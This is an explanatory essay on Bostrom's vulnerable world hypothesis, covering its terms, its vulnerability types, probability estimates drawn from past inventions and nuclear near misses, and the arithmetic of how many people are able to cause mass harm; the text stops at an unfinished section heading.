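# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and Technologies That Become Easy to Misuse

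## The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly changes how it polices individuals and coordinates states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and formulated it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His examples include do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, and weapons that give a decisive advantage to whichever side strikes first. He concluded that targeted measures can protect against some inventions of this kind, but that a general ability to survive them would require far stronger policing than any state now has and far stronger global governance.

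The worry predates Bostrom's hypothesis. The entry on the hypothesis at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, finds an early expression of it in Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) attributed the danger to geography and politics. Industry had always had new territory to expand into, but that room was running out, and the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for what people could now do in it. He thought banning the worst technologies would not help because the sciences behind them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would be enough. The safeguard he had left, quoted in the forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".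 The dangerous actors in his essay are mostly states, whereas *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, focused on individuals. Joy pointed out that a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups who had only the knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected self-replication to amplify it. The astronomer Martin Rees covered both error and terror in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum asked how states could still keep their citizens safe once many people had drones, engineered germs and hacking tools. Bostrom added a definition, a threshold for what counts as disaster, and a classification of the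 ways disaster could come about.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom starts from a real event and changes one fact. On the morning of 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what Szilard would do if physics had instead allowed a bomb to be made by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

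In Bostrom's counterfactual, Szilard tries secrecy. If he asks his colleagues to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining why would spread the secret. The real Szilard did persuade some physicists not to publish, though Bostrom notes that others refused because they wanted their work in the journals or held openness sacred. In the counterfactual, even if all his friends kept quiet, that would only delay the discovery, since ordinary progress in physics would soon let any inventive science student work out the trick.

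Szilard then goes to the government. In reality, he enlisted Albert Einstein, the two wrote to President Roosevelt, and the result was the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In this scenario, Roosevelt would instead have to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, closing university departments and dismissing staff and students without being able to tell anyone the reason. The dismissed physicists would speculate about it, and some would guess right. Some of those would tell a colleague to show that they were in the know. Someone who thought the ban wrong might publish on principle. As a precedent, Bostrom cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. When many people can each release a secret on their own, the probability that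 someone does so approaches one as their number grows. Even if the ban held in the United States, it would not stop physicists abroad from making the same discovery.

The remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments could probably find the political will, but civilization depends so heavily on metal that nobody could eliminate it. A government could ban glassmaking and seize existing panes, but pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. It could collect batteries, but people would hide some. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and a few people who just want to see what happens would keep destroying cities. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, while the authorities raid homes, pay informants and execute on the spot anyone found with forbidden materials.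 In his pessimistic version, the state collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until no one is left who can assemble a bomb. Survivors would still remember the method, and any society that relearned how to make sheet glass and generators could use it again.

In this story, each ordinary safeguard fails for a different reason. Other people rediscover the secret, a ban can't be justified in public without revealing what it protects, and the ingredients are too common to control. The story shows that such a technology is conceivable but not how probable it is, because Bostrom simply stipulates the physics. He concludes that we were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, which assumes that nobody could have known this beforehand. That assumption seems fair for 1933, when the most eminent man in the field dismissed the idea of atomic power as moonshine.

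### The urn and the exact claim

Bostrom generalizes from the story by picturing invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). Nuclear weapons, as they actually are, were a gray ball. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than to care or wisdom. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, a point close to Joy's remark that ideas, unlike uranium, "can't be put back in a box". "Technology" here covers scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and organizational techniques as well as machines.

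The urn image is somewhat misleading. A commenter in the discussion thread *The vulnerable world hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper* objected that it makes devastation look inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw the black ball, but added that Bostrom does not say this. Bostrom partly corrects the image himself. He describes a more realistic urn in which the balls have textures that hint at their color, elastic bands tie some of them together, and a crowd of scuffling prospectors reaches in at once.

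His exact statement drops the urn. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless by then it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Nearly everything depends on the terms. The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features, all of which Bostrom finds in the present one:

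- Preventive policing is limited. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states or protecting global commons, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
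- Motives are diverse. There is a large population of actors, people and states alike, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of perceived self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual; how many they are is a question for evidence.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" also includes states' incomplete control over the people within them. Murders still happen even in well-run states. A society can survive this as long as each murderer can kill only a few people.

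"Devastation of civilization" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent today would be about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War as a share of population, and that in the Great Depression world output fell by perhaps 15 percent and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is therefore high by historical standards, though well short of human extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know when the consequences of carrying on as we are would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or a world government, and a catastrophe need not be total for that. A stricter version of the hypothesis would set the threshold at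 extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential, and someone might well accept Bostrom's version while rejecting the stricter one. The urn metaphor blurs this difference, because a ball that "destroys" the civilization that draws it sounds like extinction.

Vulnerabilities can open and close. In the easy-nukes scenario, the vulnerability opens when someone finds the simple recipe. It closes when people can affordably keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can build the device. The window of vulnerability is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and adequate protection against it. If protection is impossible, as Bostrom suspects may be the case for nuclear weapons, the window never closes unless technology regresses.

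### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, which exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. How easy the technology must be to use depends on how much damage one incident does. If a team of five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. A well-funded terrorist group would be a much greater threat than it is now, but Bostrom doubts that this amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would be destroyed within a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect,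 and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore needs either moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause or extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause. Both cases depend on the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the empowered actors, meaning everyone able to use the technology, whatever their motives.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, destruction remains difficult, but some powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and, in the default condition, have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Each could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, in large part because nobody expected to be able to find all of an enemy's missile submarines. Nuclear strategists widely credit this with keeping the Cold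 War stable. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if one nuclear explosion had disabled other warheads over a much larger radius, and if launches had been so hard to detect that neither side could fire on warning. The side that struck first would have annihilated the other and come through relatively unscathed, or might have believed that it would. Even if neither government wanted a war, one could attack because it feared that the other, equally afraid, would attack first. Part of this counterfactual may have been true for a while. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

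The important difference between the first-strike scenario and easy nukes is who has to be willing to act. A handful of nuclear states would be little cause for alarm if only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would ever do it, but a first strike that looks like self-preservation appeals to ordinary leaders.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, nobody can devastate civilization alone, but very many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming." If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might have faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of the usual forecast of about 3°C. More abundant fossil fuel or more expensive clean energy would also have made warming worse. Bostrom concedes in a note that such a sensitive climate would probably have prevented complex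 life from evolving, and offers a less far-fetched variant. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, are also very strong greenhouse gases, and industry might have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed a delayed effect on the climate.

To estimate how strong the incentive would have to be, Bostrom imagines an action open to almost everyone that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. At X = 0 few people would do it. He guesses that half of humanity would take the action at a small value of X, perhaps under 1 percent, and supports the guess with how little most people give to global charity. This support is weak, as he partly admits, because people may accept a larger loss to avoid contributing to a harm than to do some good. But even if the value were several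 times larger, the temptation would still be a very ordinary one.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a matter of bad luck, which Bostrom carefully distinguishes from failures of coordination. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo device would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. If the earlier calculation had contained such a mistake, and the air had been able to burn, the 1945 test would have ended human history.

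Bostrom does not treat this as a clean example of a Type-0 vulnerability, although it looks like a pure accident. Suppose the project's leaders had calculated a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would presumably have preferred to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. The disaster would then result from the race, making it a Type-2a vulnerability, like safe first strike, but with probabilistic harm. For a Type-0 vulnerability, Bostrom requires that the key actors would have gone ahead even if adequately coordinated, because they sincerely but mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Published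 analyses give this a completely negligible chance, but Bostrom argues that they could contain a hidden error, as the Castle Bravo calculation did, and that such an error is far more likely than the disaster would be if the analyses were correct.

Type-0 fits the hypothesis a little awkwardly because its definition, unlike those of the other types, does not refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. A world with perfect policing and a perfectly effective world authority would also run the strangelet experiment if its best physicists had made the same mistake.

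### Stabilization, and what Bostrom does not claim

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. To stabilize the world, in Bostrom's sense, is to change the default condition enough that an existing vulnerability does not end in catastrophe, and he lists four possible routes:

1. Restrict technological development, so that the dangerous capability never arrives.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer holds a large population with the usual wide range of them.
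3. Establish preventive policing so effective that it stops prohibited acts before anyone can carry them out.
4. Establish global governance that can reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states.

The responses on this list follow from the wording of the hypothesis. Restricting technology would keep its "if" clause from being met, and each of the others would remove one feature of the default condition. Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or reforming motives. Joy had wanted "relinquishment", a deliberate halt to certain kinds of research, and Bostrom agrees that giving up particularly dangerous lines of work can make sense. But he considers halting all invention unrealistic and so damaging that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing motives would do little against easy nukes unless it almost eliminated the apocalyptic residual. He thinks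 policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. In his most extreme illustration, policing means continuous surveillance of everyone.

Bostrom's paper is more guarded than an argument for a surveillance state. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He and Matthew van der Merwe repeat both points in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, their popular version of the paper. The economist Robin Hanson, who is skeptical of the paper's drift, grants in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the paper never asserts that our world is vulnerable.

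Bostrom says that the hypothesis supplies one reason, neglected in earlier debates, to favor stronger policing or a world authority, but he does not say that either would be good on balance. He names several dangers to weigh against it, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government that ends political progress for good, and he cautions that his brief treatment of them does not mean he finds them weak. The reason supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that could devastate civilization, along with other kinds of control where they help create that ability. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he puts no number on that probability.

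## What the record of past inventions can and cannot show

The obvious way to estimate the missing probability is to look at history. People have been inventing things for thousands of years, and no invention has yet devastated civilization. Bostrom takes little comfort from this, since in his view "we have just been lucky". An optimist can answer that this record is just what we would expect if the urn held no black balls.

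Smaller societies have a worse record. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples did not invent them. In a note, he cites Jared Diamond's account of how the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. If Diamond is right, a few cultures have at least partly destroyed themselves with their own techniques. Worldwide civilization has so far survived its inventions, but it is only one case.

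### Counting safe draws

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending rapid technological progress against Bostrom, Maxwell Tabarrok uses the record to estimate the ratio of black balls to white. He counts at least 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers, adds a guess for everything that nobody patents or publishes, and arrives at more than 500 million draws. He takes about 1 in 500 million as a reasonable upper bound on the ratio.

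He asks how safe each draw must have been for our survival to be unsurprising. Suppose that every batch of 100,000 inventions had a 99 percent chance of containing no black ball. The patents and papers alone make 2,200 batches, and the chance that none of them contains a black ball is 0.99 to the power of 2,200, or about 1 in 4 billion. For that outcome to be more likely than not, each batch must have had about a 99.97 percent chance of containing no black ball, or 99.993 percent if humanity has made a billion draws.

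One in 500 million is a little too low to be an upper bound on the share of black balls. If that were the true share, 500 million draws would still have a 37 percent chance of including no black ball, which is too high to rule out that share. At the usual 5 percent cut-off, the bound is nearer 1 in 170 million. Tabarrok doesn't find the figure very reassuring. He calculates that if invention keeps accelerating, people might be making 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now. Even if each batch had a 99.993 percent chance of being safe, the chance of getting through one such year without a black ball would be about 12 percent.

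A more direct approach is to ask how likely the next stretch of inventions is to be safe. Let θ be the share of black balls in a very large urn, and suppose that before the first draw we consider every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n safe draws, Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells us to weight each value by (1−θ)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced such a record. The chance that the next m draws are also safe is then the average of (1−θ)ᵐ under those weights:

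P(next m safe) = ∫₀¹ (n+1)(1−θ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dθ = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

With m = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession. After a thousand safe inventions, the next one is 99.9 percent likely to be safe, but the chance that the next thousand are all safe is only about even (1,001/2,001). After 500 million safe inventions, the chance that the next 500 million are all safe is also about even.

The formula goes to zero as m grows, but this doesn't prove that a black ball must come eventually, because the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence) already assumes it. Spreading probability evenly over all values of θ gives no weight to the single value θ = 0, an urn without black balls. Other priors give very different answers from the same thousand safe draws. One is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on shares near 0 or 1. In *What Are the Odds?*, an estimate of the risk of nuclear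 war, Lundgren (2013) describes it as the conventional choice when nothing is known about a probability.

| Prior on the share of black balls | Chance that the next 1,000 inventions are safe, after 1,000 safe ones |
|---|---|
| All shares equally likely | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 71% |
| Half the probability on no black balls, the rest spread evenly | 99.95% |

The record is good evidence against frequent black balls but almost no evidence against rare ones. In the last row, someone who starts with even odds that the urn holds no black balls ends up 99.9 percent sure of it. This happens because the alternative consists almost entirely of urns in which black balls are common, which a thousand safe draws would rule out. Nobody who worries about black balls thinks that a tenth of all inventions are lethal. If the alternative is instead that 1 ball in 5 billion is black, a run of 500 million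 safe draws has a 90 percent chance of happening anyway, and the same person moves only from 50 to about 52 percent.

Tabarrok agrees that the record can't settle the matter. He cites Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey whose confidence in the farmer grows with every feeding and is highest just before Thanksgiving. In his view, only three things could decide the question: emptying the urn, drawing a black ball, or finding a theory that explains what the urn can contain. One such theory, he suggests, is that conservation of energy means anything cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilization could also be used to build a more resilient one. He doesn't claim that this is true, and engineered pathogens are hard to reconcile with it, since a germ that copies itself needs hardly any energy from its maker.

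How to count inventions is a separate difficulty. The unit hardly matters in the formula, as long as we count past and future inventions the same way, because the answer depends on the ratio of m to n. The chance reaches one half when humanity has doubled its total number of inventions. At Tabarrok's rate of 3 billion inventions a year, that would take two to four months.

The estimated risk per invention, however, depends heavily on which inventions are counted. Most patented inventions could never have caused a catastrophe, and counting another million improvements to door hinges makes the average invention look safer without providing any evidence about gene synthesis. If only one invention in a million gave people a new kind of power, such as control over the atomic nucleus, the relevant sample would be 500, and 500 inventions without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of 1 in 500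 for each. Some inventions in the sample may also still turn out to be black balls. Tabarrok points out that if nuclear war were to kill billions, quantum mechanics would prove to have been a black ball, and nobody could have predicted this when physicists were developing it.

The calculation also assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones, which Tabarrok says may be "suspect." It is hard to name anything invented before the twentieth century that could have killed 15 percent of humanity within a few years, so most of the safe inventions in the record date from a time when people probably couldn't have made anything that dangerous. Later inventions may also bring better defenses, as Tabarrok argues, which could lower the risk per invention. The count alone doesn't show whether that risk is rising or falling.

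### What survivors can learn from surviving

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that only survivors can read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made this point about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes in *Anthropic Shadow*. Nobody can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing, so they concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the danger of such events. The same reasoning would make our record nearly worthless as evidence about inventions that kill everyone.

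Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He uses a simple model, close to one in the earlier paper. Before each generation there is some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has, say, a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. If the chance of an eruption is 50 percent, people who come late in a long history will probably find traces of eruptions in only about one generation in eleven, because histories with many eruptions seldom have survivors. The record would then understate the true rate by a factor of 5.5, the figure Ćirković and colleagues gave.

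Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it omits a piece of evidence. If eruptions were that frequent, life would have only a 55 percent chance of surviving each generation and practically no chance of surviving a hundred. The existence of living observers is therefore strong evidence for a lower rate. He shows that the two effects cancel, so after a long enough history the observed frequency is a fair estimate.

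To illustrate this, Thomas adds a Martian who studies the same geological record. She would exist whatever happened on Earth, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her estimate. An Earthling who knows everything she knows, except which of the two he is, has no reason to reach a different one. Thomas expects some philosophers to contest the premise that we should match our confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there are. On balance his argument seems right, and it makes our survival evidence about risk, though only about risks that stay roughly constant, as they do in his model.

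Selection matters even less for the hypothesis as Bostrom defined it, because a catastrophe that kills 15 percent of humanity leaves 85 percent alive to look back on it. If half of all possible histories contain such an event, and we weight each history by the number of people left to look back on it, about 54 percent of those people would see no such event in their past, compared with 50 percent without selection. If the event killed 80 percent of humanity, the figure would be 83 percent. Selection explains most of what we see only when the event comes close to causing extinction.

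Forum writers have made similar points about the Cold War. A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* thinks no nuclear incident would have killed more than a quarter of the world's population, too few for us to infer much from our own existence. The commenter doesn't establish that upper bound, which assumes that famine afterward would have been limited. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* argues that if there were many near misses, there should also be many possible histories in which some countries were bombed and people survived elsewhere, yet we don't live in one of them.

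The post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares asking why there was no nuclear war with asking why King George VI had exactly five siblings. Nobody could know that he had five in a world where he had six, but that doesn't explain the size of his family. The comparison goes too far, as a reply to the post points out, because the number of royal siblings doesn't affect how many people are around to ask, while a nuclear war would. But the post is right that someone who wants to know whether deterrence worked or leaders were lucky learns nothing useful from being told that nobody would be asking if war had broken out.

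### The near misses

In the clean record of past inventions, one that nearly caused a catastrophe counts the same as a harmless gadget. We should learn more by studying the near-catastrophes, and the best-documented ones are nuclear.

Edward Teller's wartime worry that a bomb might ignite the air shows how physicists checked a possible black ball. It was not a physical near miss, because the air could not burn. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller brought the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, among others. In an explanation that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, Bethe compared the material around an exploding bomb with the inside of a star. That material is much cooler than the center of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be even rarer in it.

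In a 1946 report, written after the first nuclear test and quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the scientists found that however hot a section of the atmosphere became, it would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions supplied. But Bostrom notes that they ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

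The Castle Bravo test is an example of a failed check. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because the scientists had left out of their calculation a lithium isotope that contributed more to the yield than the one they were relying on. The blast wrecked much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists got the yield estimate wrong and not the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. This is a fair warning about expert confidence, but the yield estimate was easier to get wrong. Overlooking a single reaction was enough to ruin it, whereas the case against ignition had a margin of safety and was supported by an independent comparison with the stars. Two examples are also far too few to give an error rate.

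People have tried harder to quantify the risk of nuclear war than that of any other narrow escape. Lundgren considers three routes to it during the Cold War: a crisis, a false alarm or other mishap, and a conventional war that escalates. For the crisis route, he begins with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance that it would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren averages their estimates to get about 21 percent, then lowers the figure because the crisis passed without a major military provocation.

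For mishaps, he uses the same kind of updating as in the urn. He converts the known incidents into 100 units of risk, counting a false missile warning as five times as risky as an ordinary mishap during a crisis, and estimates how often one unit leads a command system to mistake a mishap for an attack. He starts at 10 percent, and one such mistake in 100 units lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Combining crises and mishaps, he gets a 44 percent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War. Adding the conventional route, and allowing for crises and alarms that could have happened but did not, raises this to 61 percent. Bostrom is referring to this estimate when he remarks that one scholar put the chance of avoiding nuclear war below one half.

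Lundgren's estimates depend heavily on one incident. On 26 September 1983, sunlight caused Soviet satellites to falsely detect five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren classes the incident as the one mistake in his data because procedure required Petrov to treat the alarm as real. Without the incident, his estimate for the mishap route would fall from 35 percent to under 15. When he halves or doubles all seven of his main assumptions in the same direction, his 44 percent estimate becomes as low as 7 percent or as high as 91.

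Bostrom names Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller as prominent scholars who hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Some optimists about nuclear weapons credit deterrence with preventing a third world war. The peace is weak evidence for their view, because Lundgren calculates that 66 years without a general war are statistically compatible with an annual chance of anywhere from 0 to 4.4 percent.

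Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* rejects combining such judgments at all. It argues that Bayesian methods can help people adjust their own guesses, but that there is no way to decide between Kennedy's and Bundy's. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, by contrast, argues that an estimate good to one or two orders of magnitude would be useful, since a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per year would be acceptable and 1 percent per year would not. At 1 percent per year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is about 45 percent.

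Even a rough estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons changes how much weight the long list of safe inventions deserves as evidence. If nuclear weapons alone carried a 44 percent risk of devastation, that one gray ball accounts for nearly half of the total risk that Tabarrok's bound allows for 500 million inventions. If the optimists are right, its share is negligible. The severity of a nuclear war also matters. Lundgren's lower figure of 300 million deaths is under 8 percent of the average world population during the Cold War, about half of Bostrom's threshold, though the economic collapse might still have been severe enough to qualify as devastation. His higher figure of 3 billion, which assumes that smoke from the fires would have caused a global famine, is far above the threshold.

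## How rare malice becomes near-certain harm when destruction is easy

The Cold War estimates concern a few governments whose leaders had strong reasons to avoid a war. In a Type-1 vulnerability, even if almost everyone able to use the technology would refuse to, the few who wouldn't are enough to cause the harm. Their number grows with the number of people able to use it.

### The arithmetic

Bostrom makes the argument in words. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, perhaps out of hatred, delusion or revenge. If bombs were easy to make, he thinks it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. He writes no formula, but a short one captures the idea:

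expected incidents a year = people able to act × share of them who try in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

If N people are able to cause an incident, and each independently has a small chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is almost exactly e^(−λ), where λ = Np, so the chance of at least one incident is about 1 − e^(−λ).

As an illustration, suppose that one able person in a million makes an attempt in a given year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that only 30,000 specialists can use the technology. That group size is realistic. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, though he adds that nobody yet knows of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. The formula gives 0.003 incidents a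 year, or a 0.3 percent chance of at least one. Now suppose the technology becomes so easy that 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people, can use it, and that people are no more malicious than before. The expected number of incidents rises to 8.2 a year, and the chance of a year without one falls to about 1 in 3,600.

| People able to act | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
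|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 82 million | 8.2 | 99.97% | practically 100% |

The smallest group in the table, 5,000 people, comes from Esvelt's (2021) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He started from the two million people who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He supposed that one in twenty had any training in mammalian cell culture and that one in twenty of those could follow a protocol for assembling a virus. While λ is small, the risk changes in proportion to each factor, so halving either guess or the share of specialists who would try halves the risk. But with 82 million people able to act, halving the share who would try still leaves a 98 percent chance of an incident each year.

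The share who try must be a yearly rate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter, but this is a count of people at one time. At one in a million, there is a 97 percent chance that a group of 30,000 specialists contains no such person. If the same 30,000 people stay in place and never change, the chance of an incident can't exceed 3 percent however long we wait. If we treat one in a million as a yearly rate, the chance within a century is 26 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, because students replace retiring specialists and a contented biologist can become desperate.

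### Ease against destructiveness

A single incident may fall far short of devastating civilization, so a Type-1 vulnerability depends on whether λ is large compared with the number of incidents that devastation would take. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" case, any halfwit could make a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. His "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom" cases each take a five-person team a year, the first to make a small bomb and the second to make a pathogen. He is sure of a vulnerability only in the pathogen case, because a single release could devastate civilization.

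In this illustration, the time to devastation depends heavily on how many people each attack kills. If each bomb killed a million people, reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would take about 1,200 bombs, or roughly 150 years at 8.2 incidents a year. If everyone alive could make a bomb, there would be 820 incidents a year, and the world would cross the threshold in about eighteen months. If a single release killed more than 1.2 billion people, 82 million able people would bring devastation within weeks, and even 30,000 specialists would have a better than even chance of causing it within about 230 years. The bombs could meet Bostrom's definition sooner, though, because people would probably abandon the remaining cities long before the 1,200th explosion, and the resulting economic collapse could satisfy its economic criterion.

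Bostrom points out in a note that the hundreds of bombers in easy nukes can be strangers with no common plan, each destroying one city, whereas one organization would find it very hard to build and deliver hundreds of bombs without getting caught. A technology that requires a team is safer, but multiplying the odds for individuals exaggerates how much safer, because a sect or terrorist group picks its members for their beliefs. Five people picked at random, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, would almost never all agree. It makes more sense to count willing groups.

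From this trade-off, Bostrom concludes that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to cause devastation could therefore be anything from one to thousands, with about equal probability for each factor of ten. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one. Halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 5 to 10 percent of a range spanning three to six factors of ten.

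This reasoning holds for technologies that ordinary people can use. When only specialists can use a technology, the expected number of attackers is well below one, and reducing malice lowers the risk roughly in proportion. Bostrom likewise thinks that closer screening of laboratory staff could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk during the first few years of a dangerous biotechnology.

### People whom punishment does not deter

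In the formula, deterrence lowers the share of people who try. The threat of prison works on an extortionist, who wants to be free to spend the ransom. It doesn't deter someone who intends to die in the attack, or who wants everyone to die, because the state can't take away anything that person still values. Bostrom therefore claims that deterrence is inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. Arresting someone after they release a contagious pathogen also comes too late to help the victims.

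Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 in every million able people would try each year if they expected no punishment, and that the threat of punishment stops 99 of them. Against burglary, that would be a success. With 82 million people able to act, it would reduce the expected number of incidents from 820 a year to 8.2, which is still catastrophic if one incident is enough. With 30,000 specialists, it would reduce the annual chance of an incident from 26 percent to 0.3 percent. Deterrence therefore helps a great deal while destruction is difficult, but loses most of its value against the worst attacks as they become easy. Punishing a bomber can still prevent that bomber's second attack, and police who can identify every culprit would probably interrupt some plots early. Interrupting plots lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, which is a separate benefit from deterrence.

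### Harm without malice

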